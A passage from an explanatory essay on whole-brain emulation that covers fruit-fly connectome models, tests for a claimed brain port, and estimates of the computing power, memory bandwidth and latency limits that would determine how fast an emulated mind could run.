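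A trained add-on can learn the task because any large network turns an image into thousands of different signals. With enough adjustable weights, the add-on can learn which button to press for which combinations of signals. The network only has to respond differently to different images, which a network with random connections can often do too.

Training can also be used legitimately, to fill gaps in the map. One team described by Zanichelli and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. The wiring came from the map, and training set only unknown quantities such as the strength of each type of synapse. The team then checked how individual types of neuron respond, which the model had not been trained to reproduce. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the model accurately predicted which neurons in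 living flies respond to different images. This showed that training had filled the gaps fairly well.

The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes another model, which identified ten types of neuron that probably coordinate grooming. When researchers switched on one inhibitory type in live flies, the flies stopped grooming almost at once, as the model had predicted.

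### Learning, chemistry and missing data

The fly models cannot learn, which is their most serious omission for anyone who wants to speed up thinking. In the 2024 model and in Eon's fly, the strength of a synapse never changes. A real male fly remembers being rejected by a female and courts differently afterwards, but either model would respond in the same way however many times it was rejected. A port with this limit could not do the mathematician's six months of work on a proof.

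A scan cannot easily supply a learning rule, because it records the synapses at one moment and not how they change. The developer of the *Doom* project stimulates two dopamine neurons whenever the player takes damage, as a kind of punishment. But this signal can teach the network only if the developer has also supplied a rule for changing its synapses.

Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study that combined a wiring map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to explain how a circuit there learns. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, but it covers only one circuit and the wiring alone was not enough to build it.

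The models also leave out most chemical modulation. Hunger, arousal and mating all change how a fly reacts to the same taste, but the 2024 model has no such states. One of its clearest failures involved a type of neuron called Usnea. Silencing Usnea disrupted feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, small proteins that can affect cells without a direct synapse. They blocked a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, and this disrupted feeding just as silencing the neuron did. This is direct evidence for Cao's worry about copies that handle only spikes.

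Evidence from worms suggests that such cases are common. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

The images of the fly's brain also do not show gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. The 2024 model starts with every neuron silent, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless something else has already excited it. This probably explains why the model got a neuron called Phantom wrong. Phantom seems to promote feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which was already silent in the model.

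Modellers need recordings of living brains to fill such gaps, but these lag far behind the maps. Schons estimates that the best recordings at single-cell resolution cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in a worm, 2% in a mouse and 1% in a fruit fly. Most are too slow to detect individual spikes. Datasets that combine recordings and wiring from the same animal are rarer still, although Google has released a preliminary one for a zebrafish.

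Even good recordings may not be enough to determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for more experiments in which researchers switch neurons on or off and watch what happens. The group, which includes Shiu, an Eon shareholder, also says that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

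### How to test a claimed port

A video of a virtual animal is weak evidence because many different programs could produce it. Four kinds of evidence would be better.

The builders should test the model on stimuli they didn't use to tune it. The 2024 fly model did well by this standard, since the team tuned it on sugar and tested it on water, bitter tastes and touch. The *Beat Saber* player failed as soon as the music changed.

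If a model works for the same reasons as the brain, silencing the same neurons should impair both in similar ways. Shiu and colleagues picked six types of neuron whose silencing weakened the model's response to water. For five of the six types, silencing the neurons in live flies also made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. This is a demanding test because a program that only imitates behaviour would not be expected to fail in the same ways as a fly.

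To test learning over time, the builders should give the model and the animal the same experiences for hours or days, then compare what each has learned and how long it remembers. No fly model described here has passed such a test.

The builders should shuffle the model's connections and run everything again. If the model still works, the animal's wiring was not responsible. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, sugar made MN9 fire in only 1 run out of 100, compared with every run using the real weights. This test is useful, but it checks only whether a signal reaches one neuron. Repeating all 164 predictions with shuffled wiring would be a stronger control. If the model includes trained parts, the builders must also retrain them on the shuffled wiring, since parts trained on the real wiring would do badly with any other.

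Eon has not published results from any of these tests for its embodied fly.

### Worms, mice and people

Sceptics often point to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but no one has yet built a convincing digital worm. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of the neurons in great electrical detail and moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model includes neuropeptides.

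The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough by itself, but it may be harder to copy than its size suggests. Most of its neurons probably do not fire spikes, and it relies heavily on signals that don't pass through synapses. Until recently, researchers also had very few recordings of its neurons.

Copying a mouse brain's wiring is much further off. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely mapped by late 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Modellers have to estimate the rest of the wiring from statistics, as Arkhipov's team did for its model of the mouse's visual cortex. Schons estimates that mapping costs more than 1,000 dollars per mouse neuron, or over 70 billion dollars for one brain. He thinks reliable recordings from a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

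The largest mapped sample of human brain is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains around 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully checked 104. Researchers have run a simplified network roughly the size of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran more slowly than real time, and it didn't use a human wiring diagram because nobody had one.

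Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around the shortage of recordings. Researchers would first learn, in worms, fish and flies, how to work out what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They would then apply those rules to a scanned mammal brain that nobody can record in full. Mapping dead tissue is slow and expensive, but it doesn't require keeping an animal alive, as recording does. The plan depends on the rules carrying over from small brains to large ones. They may not, because, as Mineault notes, wiring largely determines function in a fly, whereas much of the function in the mammalian cortex comes from learning.

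## Estimating the computing power a port needs

Someone with a complete wiring diagram and a rule for every neuron would still need a computer powerful enough to run them. Estimates for a human brain range from about 10¹² operations a second, which an ordinary graphics card can do, to 10⁴³, which is roughly 10²² times what the largest data centre of 2026 can do. (10¹² is a 1 followed by twelve zeros, or a trillion.) The usual unit is the *FLOP/s*, one floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

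The estimates vary mostly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail matters. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) gives two figures for a fruit fly with the same wiring: 10⁹ FLOP/s with very simple neurons, and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with detailed ones, which is more than a million times as much. The paper calls the simple neurons almost certainly too simple. Shiu's team later used neurons of that kind to predict a good deal about feeding and grooming, so the lower figure is more credible now than it was in 2018.

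### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second and by the number of operations needed to compute a spike's effect. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) covers this method in detail. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy.

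Most estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and Bostrom's 1998 paper used 100 as an average, which gave him about 10¹⁷ operations a second. But spikes use energy, and according to one calculation that Carlsmith cites, if every neuron in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Bostrom's rate.

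In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one operation. In a real synapse the current rises and then fades over some milliseconds, and the electronics researcher Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for things he may have missed.

The low estimate is then 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high one is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. The operations don't need to be very precise. Synapses seem to have only a modest number of distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 values, would be enough.

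This calculation assumes that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, which isn't true in many simulation programs. A program that updates every synapse every millisecond makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes that arrive.

The program also has to decide when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might look like a small extra cost. But a program may have to check each neuron 1,000 times a second or more, even if it fires only once, and that cancels most of the saving. Carlsmith gives these figures for 10¹¹ neurons:

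| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit, as in artificial networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks reproducing the brain's abilities would not require a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron. If he is right, firing decisions fit within the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He also thinks it plausible that learning fits within this range and that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, add comparatively little. A program can update slow signals less often because they change less often, but this depends on whether it can summarise the chemistry in a few numbers.

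### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina instead of counting synapses, because programmers could already make computers do the retina's job. The retina has a million output cells that each produce ten results a second, and a computer needs 100 instructions to compute each result, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to account for the rest of the brain and got 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

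The retina-based estimate agrees well with the synapse count, but Carlsmith gives it less weight. Its multiplier depends on the assumption that the rest of the brain is like the retina. The cortex learns and has loops throughout, while the retina passes signals almost entirely in one direction and does the same job throughout life.

The starting figure is also doubtful. Moravec's programs only approximated what the retina does. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the actual spikes of retinal cells, and Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10 million FLOP/s or more for each cell. A million cells would therefore need at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling that up by Moravec's method would give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates very little weight, less than he gives estimates based on the visual cortex,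 which he already calls weak evidence. He is also unsure how much computing it takes to replicate the retina's work fully.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They didn't pick one estimate. They listed possible levels of detail and worked out the processing and memory that each would need for a human brain in real time. These are some of their levels:

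| What the program keeps track of | Processing (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each small piece of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Amounts of about 100 small molecules in each piece | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Amounts of about 1,000 proteins and other molecules in each piece | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
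| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The row for spiking neurons contains an arithmetic error. Its figures of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each, and 1,000 time steps a second multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. Carlsmith also noticed this. A factor of ten is small in a table that covers 28 orders of magnitude, but it would mean that a speed-up needs ten times as much computing power.

Memory grows much more slowly than processing in the first few rows. Going from spiking neurons to the electrical state of each piece multiplies the processing by 10,000 but increases the memory by only a quarter. A more detailed model has to calculate its numbers more often and with longer formulas, even when it doesn't have many more of them to store.

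At a workshop in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants which level of detail would be enough. They agreed only loosely, on somewhere between spiking neurons and small molecules. That puts the requirement between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range. Carlsmith points out that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

### How much computing one neuron does

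Critics of the low estimates mostly object to treating a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, argued in 2015 that this ignores a lot of computation inside the cell, particularly in the dendrites. He estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, a million times Carlsmith's preferred figure.

Dettmers was right that dendrites do more than pass signals along. One study of living animals found that dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body. The disagreement is about how much computation it takes to calculate the result of this activity.

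Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's project, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Simulating a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendrites takes 1,000 additions, plus perhaps 10 operations to turn the total into a decision, or 1,010 operations in all. If the neuron has ten dendritic branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-operation step, which takes 1,100 operations across the ten. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final step, which takes another 20 and brings the total to 1,120, only 11% more than without dendrites. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these extra steps than there are inputs. In this example, even the largest possible number of branches would raise the number of operations only about elevenfold.

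The argument compares the branches with a simulated neuron that processes every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's synapse count includes operations only when spikes arrive. With 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes one operation. If the neuron has 100 branches and the program must recalculate all of them every millisecond, the computation increases at least a hundredfold. A good program might skip the branches where nothing has changed, but nobody has shown that this always works.

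In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 units each accounted for about 95% of the variation in the voltage and predicted the spikes very accurately. In its *In the Spotlight*, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, part of the team's own university, equates one real neuron to 600 to 900 artificial ones.

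Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to a chemical signal only if the membrane voltage is already raised. When the team removed these receptors' effect, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the large network needs. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps for each of 128 units, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. Each multiplication is followed by an addition, so the network does roughly 10 million of each per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimate based on synapse count gives at most a million FLOP/s for a neuron with 10,000 synapses, so the network needs at least 20,000 times more.

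Dettmers's figure was about right if every neuron needs such a network, but the study shows only that a network of this size is sufficient. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller one might be enough, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes one. This network builds in some knowledge of how neurons work, such as memory that leaks away at different speeds. It matched the same kind of detailed neuron model with a few thousand adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had millions. If there are 5,000 of these numbers and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the network needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁸ for the brain. Three years of work thus reduced the estimate by a factor of 2,000.

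Some evidence suggests, however, that a figure based on rat cells may be too low. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applied the same test to human cells, which have larger and more complicated dendrites. Networks of a given size predicted neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex less accurately than the matching rat neurons. All these studies also use a simulated neuron as the target, so the network will miss anything important that the simulation leaves out and use capacity unnecessarily on any simulated detail that the brain doesn't use.

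Even if predicting a neuron's behaviour takes a large network, the neuron can't necessarily do everything a large network can. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, as Carlsmith remarks, but nobody can use a hurricane to run software. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, trying to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If it could learn that, the high estimate would be much more convincing.

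### Carlsmith's judgement

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything a human brain does, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

He has several modest reasons. Fairly simple models have predicted the spikes of several kinds of neuron well, at least under laboratory conditions. A few circuits whose function researchers know turned out to do something simple. For example, one locust neuron that detects approaching objects seems to carry out a handful of operations, such as multiplying and taking a logarithm, which a program could do directly. The units in artificial networks are far simpler than neurons, but large networks of them do very complex things. This was a reasonable point in 2020 and is much stronger now. Several of the neuroscientists he spoke to also expected simple neuron models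 to be adequate.

The successes may not be typical, though. They come largely from circuits close to the senses and muscles, where researchers can see what goes in and what comes out. Carlsmith suspects that researchers lack simple models of deeper parts of the brain because inputs and outputs are harder to see there, but simple models may also fail there. He acknowledges that his experts were not a representative sample, and that those willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

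Physics provides a rough check on the highest estimates. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain uses no more than about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 10²² bits a second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that a computer would need more FLOP/s than limits of this kind suggest, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The principle doesn't limit how many operations a computer might need to imitate one physical event in the brain.

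Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ may be too low for a port in the strict sense. He asks how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. He bases his estimate mostly on modelling the signals between cells, which is close to what a port does, but some of his reasons for a low figure, such as the locust neuron, involve replacing the biology with a formula. Someone who copies a brain without understanding it can't do that. For them, 10¹⁵ is better treated as optimistic, and something between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ seems a safer basis for planning.

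### Memory, bandwidth and links

Working programs also need far more computing power than is estimated on paper. In 2006, researchers used an IBM supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons, each divided into six parts, with 11 billion synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the machine could nominally do 11.5 trillion operations a second and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. In that time it could have done about 6 million operations for every synapse, compared with 100 in Carlsmith's high estimate. Old software and a detailed neuron model account for some of the gap, and processors waiting for data probably account for much of the rest.

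A computer first needs enough memory to store the model, including which neurons each synapse joins and how strong the synapse is. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, but he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program generated the connections afresh each time it needed them. This method works for random wiring but not for a port, which has to preserve the wiring of a particular brain.

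Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the processing power and computer memory needed for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like the 2024 fly model. The other divides each neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and lets synapses weaken or strengthen over short periods. Neither model includes chemical modulation or can form lasting memories. The estimates also leave out the computation needed to fit the model to data beforehand, which can be substantial and which the team found no reliable way to predict.

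| Animal | Processing (FLOP/s) | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Within one modern graphics processor | Fits on the same processor | One processor |
| Fruit fly | Within one modern graphics processor | Fits on the same processor | One processor |
| Mouse | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ | 1–2 terabytes | A small cluster |
| Human | About 10¹⁹ | 1,000–3,000 terabytes | One of the largest AI clusters |

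An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and has 80 gigabytes of memory. A port of a mouse brain needs 5 to 10 of these chips for the operations and 13 to 25 for the memory. A port of a human brain needs 10,000 for the operations and between about 12,500 and 37,500 for the memory. In both cases, the builder has to buy more chips than the operations require in order to store the synapses.

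The next limit is *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a processor can read its own memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If 1,000 terabytes are spread over 100,000 of these chips, each chip holds 10 gigabytes and takes about 3 milliseconds to read it all. But a program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds would have to read all of it 30 times faster to keep up with the brain. The cluster would therefore run at a thirtieth of the brain's speed, even though it can do ten times the necessary arithmetic.

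Engineers call this gap the *memory wall*, and it has been widening. According to figures cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, processing power has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of the links between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, that is about 59,000 times more processing power, 110 times more memory bandwidth and 29 times more bandwidth between chips. The links matter because a neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others, many of which will be on a different chip. The team considers moving data, rather than arithmetic, the main constraint for models of mammal brains.

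One remedy is to compute only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith's synapse count is based on this approach, whereas the 10¹⁹ in the table is for a program that updates everything at every step, which is the main reason the two differ by a factor of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such *event-driven* programs would cut the processing by a few orders of magnitude. The savings shrink in dense networks with many spikes, where keeping track of events itself takes a lot of processing. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons also change continuously, so they need updating even between spikes. Most software for graphics processors still supports event-driven work poorly.

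Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories, is a neuromorphic machine, meaning that its hardware is designed to work like a network of neurons. It holds 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching the brain's synapses would take around 800 machines on the lowest count of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 8,000 if there are 10¹⁵.

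*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. That is fair for models that need to run only at the brain's speed or slower, but less clearly true for models meant to run faster.

### What a speed-up costs

A brain model that runs *s* times faster than the brain must do the same operations in 1/*s* of the time, so it needs at least *s* times as many FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a mind at normal speed takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one H100 provides. At 10,000 times normal speed, the factor Yudkowsky and Soares use, it takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s.

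In 2024, the company xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips with a theoretical capacity of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have several times as many chips, and each chip is more than twice as fast, so a reasonable estimate for one of these centres is 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table shows what a centre of that size could support if it used all of its capacity to run a single mind.

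| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s at the brain's speed | FLOP/s at 10,000 times that speed | Largest speed-up with 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse count, low end | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 100 million |
| Carlsmith's central judgement | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 1 million |
| Synapse count, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²¹ | 10,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, updating everything at each step | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ | 100 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
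| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state of each piece | 10²² | 10²⁶ | 0.1 |

On Carlsmith's figure, a 10,000-fold speed-up would take 1% of one large data centre, which several companies could afford today if they had the software. On the seven-layer estimate, the same speed-up would take 20,000 such centres, and one centre would run slower than a living brain. Nobody knows which row of the table is right. People who quote a thousand-fold or million-fold speed-up based on comparing neurons with transistors are therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the answer is in the top half of the table.

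Memory bandwidth is also harder to supply than arithmetic. A faster mind has the same number of synapses and needs no more room to store them, but the machine has to read them *s* times as often. Even an event-driven program must fetch at least one stored strength for each spike at a synapse. If each strength takes up one byte, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes a second at normal speed and 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ at 10,000 times normal speed. All of the H100s in the 2024 Colossus together can read about 3 × 10¹⁷ bytes a second. So a mind that would use a tenth of that cluster's arithmetic would need between a third of its memory bandwidth and about 30 times all of it. Chips that keep each synapse beside the circuit that uses it would help a great deal, which is another reason to take neuromorphic machines seriously.

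The mind's surroundings also have to speed up, unless the mind is willing to wait for them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a virtual world that convinces all the senses would need several hundred trillion FLOP/s. They called this a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs, which is true if the brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but if it needs only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, the virtual world could add a third or a half to the total. That total rises with the speed of the port. A port that only proves theorems could use a text display instead of a virtual world.

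The 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that would run one mind at 10,000 times normal speed could also run 10,000 minds at normal speed. Running the separate minds is much easier, because chips running different minds don't have to wait for each other's signals, as chips running parts of one fast mind do.

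## Calculating how much faster a port could run

Extra processors speed up a single mind only if programmers can divide its work among them, and only if the partial results come back in time for the next step. A hundred clerks can add a hundred columns of figures in the time one clerk needs for a single column, but no column is finished sooner. The most famous estimates ignore these conditions. They compare the speed of a neuron with that of a transistor, or a nerve fibre with a cable, and assume that thinking would speed up by the same ratio.

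### What the famous ratios compare

Two of the ratios come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors whose clocks tick about 2 billion times a second (2 GHz), a ratio of 10 million. This ratio doesn't measure how much each does per spike or tick. A processor circuit can do something like add two numbers between clock ticks, while a neuron may combine signals from thousands of synapses between spikes.

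Bostrom's other ratio compares the fastest nerve fibres, at 120 metres a second, with light, which is about 2.5 million times faster. He uses it to show how big a brain can get. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a living brain has to fit into about 0.11 cubic metres, a ball 60 centimetres across. An electronic one could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, a ball about 1,000 kilometres across. But signals would take as long to cross a machine that large as to cross the living brain, so it would gain no speed from the faster signals.

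Yudkowsky and Soares start from 100 spikes and a billion transistor switches a second, which also gives a ratio of 10 million, and then divide by 1,000. They divide because, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suppose that hundreds of transistors together represent the strength of one spike, and that these must change state 1,000 times in a row because 999 interactions alter the spike along its way. The result, 10,000, is the time between two spikes divided by the time 1,000 transistor switches take in series. The number of transistors working in parallel doesn't affect this figure, as long as every neuron has its own transistors.

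That condition is hard to meet. A large chip has about 100 billion transistors, roughly one for each neuron in a human brain. At 300 transistors per neuron, computing the spikes would take 300 such chips, and the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, at ten transistors each, would take another 10,000. Chip makers could produce that many, but nobody has built such a machine.

### The hundred-step argument

The best reason to take these ratios seriously is that the brain can fit very few successive steps into a quick judgement. The *serial depth* of a computation is the number of steps that must be done one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a serial depth of three, because four people can add four pairs at once, two of them can then add the four sums in pairs, and one can add the last two.

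People can recognise a picture in a few hundred milliseconds. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to take in its inputs and fire, so the brain must recognise the picture in about a hundred steps. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in the early 1980s. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) called the small number of steps the most obvious biological constraint on theories of thinking. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for similar tasks, according to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*.

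In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) concluded that the brain can't work like a conventional computer, which keeps its knowledge in a passive memory and looks things up as needed. He also estimated that a neuron firing 100 times a second can send only about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. Most of the brain's power must therefore come from its huge number of connections working at once.

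Feldman meant his argument to explain the brain, but it also suggests how quickly a parallel machine could do the same work. An ideal machine would have a separate circuit for every synapse. At each step, it would multiply each of a neuron's inputs by its weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that with enough processors, the time needed to add N numbers grows only with the logarithm of N. For 10,000 inputs, adding in pairs takes 14 rounds. The multiplication before and the comparison after bring the total to 16 operations in a row. If each operation takes a nanosecond, the machine would finish a hundred steps in 1.6 microseconds, which is about 300,000 times faster than a person who needs half a second.

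The ratio is the same for longer thinking. A brain that takes 5 milliseconds per step can do at most 200 steps in a row each second, or 5.8 million in an eight-hour working day. The ideal machine would do the same 5.8 million steps in less than a tenth of a second.

The hundred-step count treats everything inside a neuron as one step, but a neuron may do much more than add. The seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a neuron takes at least 20,000 times as much arithmetic as the synapse count, though most of that arithmetic can be done in parallel. Counted the same way as before, each simulated millisecond needs only a little over 100 operations in sequence. An ideal machine would take about 0.1 microseconds to do them, so it would still be nearly 10,000 times faster than the brain, although it would have to be gigantic.

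Serial depth becomes a barrier at the finest level of detail. Programs that simulate individual molecules usually advance by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before. Simulating a second of brain activity would therefore take about 10¹⁵ consecutive steps. Even at a nanosecond per step, this would take about 12 days, and adding processors would not shorten it.

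A computer isn't limited to a hundred steps. Bostrom notes that many important algorithms are hard to divide among processors, so a mind with fast serial hardware could use methods that a brain can't. Yudkowsky goes further in a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, arguing that a skilled builder who can run a billion sequential operations per second should need fewer operations in total to produce general intelligence. Jacob Cannell, the engineer who wrote that post, replies that a purely serial processor wastes nearly all of its circuitry and that the most successful AI systems use shallow, highly parallel networks.

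This dispute is mostly about designing a new mind, but a port has to follow the brain's own procedure, in which many neurons work at once and few steps happen in sequence. To use a chip's serial speed, programmers have to make each circuit do the work of many neurons in turn.

### Sharing processors and fetching from memory

Existing chips take turns in this way. An H100, the AI chip used for comparison earlier, does about a million operations per nanosecond. It needs 0.1 seconds to do one operation for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. The brain completes the same step in about 5 milliseconds, so the chip is 20 times slower, even though its transistors are millions of times faster than neurons. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could do the arithmetic in a microsecond, 5,000 times faster than the brain. An event-driven program could be faster still, because at an average of one spike a second,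 only one synapse in 200 receives a spike in any 5 milliseconds.

The numbers also have to reach the processor. In the brain, a synapse stores its strength where it is used. A graphics processor (GPU) keeps most of its numbers in separate memory chips, which take at least 100 nanoseconds to deliver one. That is six times as long as the ideal machine needs for a whole neural step. Programmers can avoid some of the delay by requesting numbers in advance, but they can't know far ahead which neurons will fire.

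Cannell writes in *Brain Efficiency* that a single GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. The builder would need about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network, and could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. The machine would have high *throughput*, meaning that the copies together would produce many results per second. But its *latency*, the time one result takes, would be no better than a person's.

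Turning those 1,000 copies into one mind that runs 1,000 times faster is difficult. When the copies have identical synapses, a chip can read each synaptic strength once and use it for every copy. A single fast mind has to finish each step before starting the next, so the chip must read the strengths again for every step. The copies lose this advantage if they learn different things, because their synapses then differ.

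### Distance and waiting

Computers that can run a human brain are also much larger than a head. A signal moving at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 0.15 metres of brain. A signal in an optical cable moves at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes 0.5 microseconds to cover the 100 metres between two distant chips in a data centre. The optical signal moves 20 million times faster but has nearly 700 times as far to go, so it crosses the data centre 30,000 times faster than the other signal crosses the brain.

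The ratio of 30,000 doesn't include delays in the switches that direct signals between chips, or in the software at each end. If these add 2 microseconds, which would be quick for a large cluster, the ratio drops to 6,000. It would be lower still for the brain's fastest fibres. At 120 metres a second, a signal crosses 0.15 metres in 1.25 milliseconds, which is 500 times as long as the 2.5 microseconds it would then take in the data centre.

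Faster transistors would not remove this limit. Sandberg notes that some devices can already switch in about a picosecond, a thousandth of a nanosecond, but that fast computation has to be small. Light travels about 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond, so a machine whose parts all had to exchange signals every picosecond would have to be smaller than a grain of rice.

Waiting is especially harmful because it limits the benefit of everything else. *Amdahl's law* gives the overall speed-up when a machine accelerates only part of a job:

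speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

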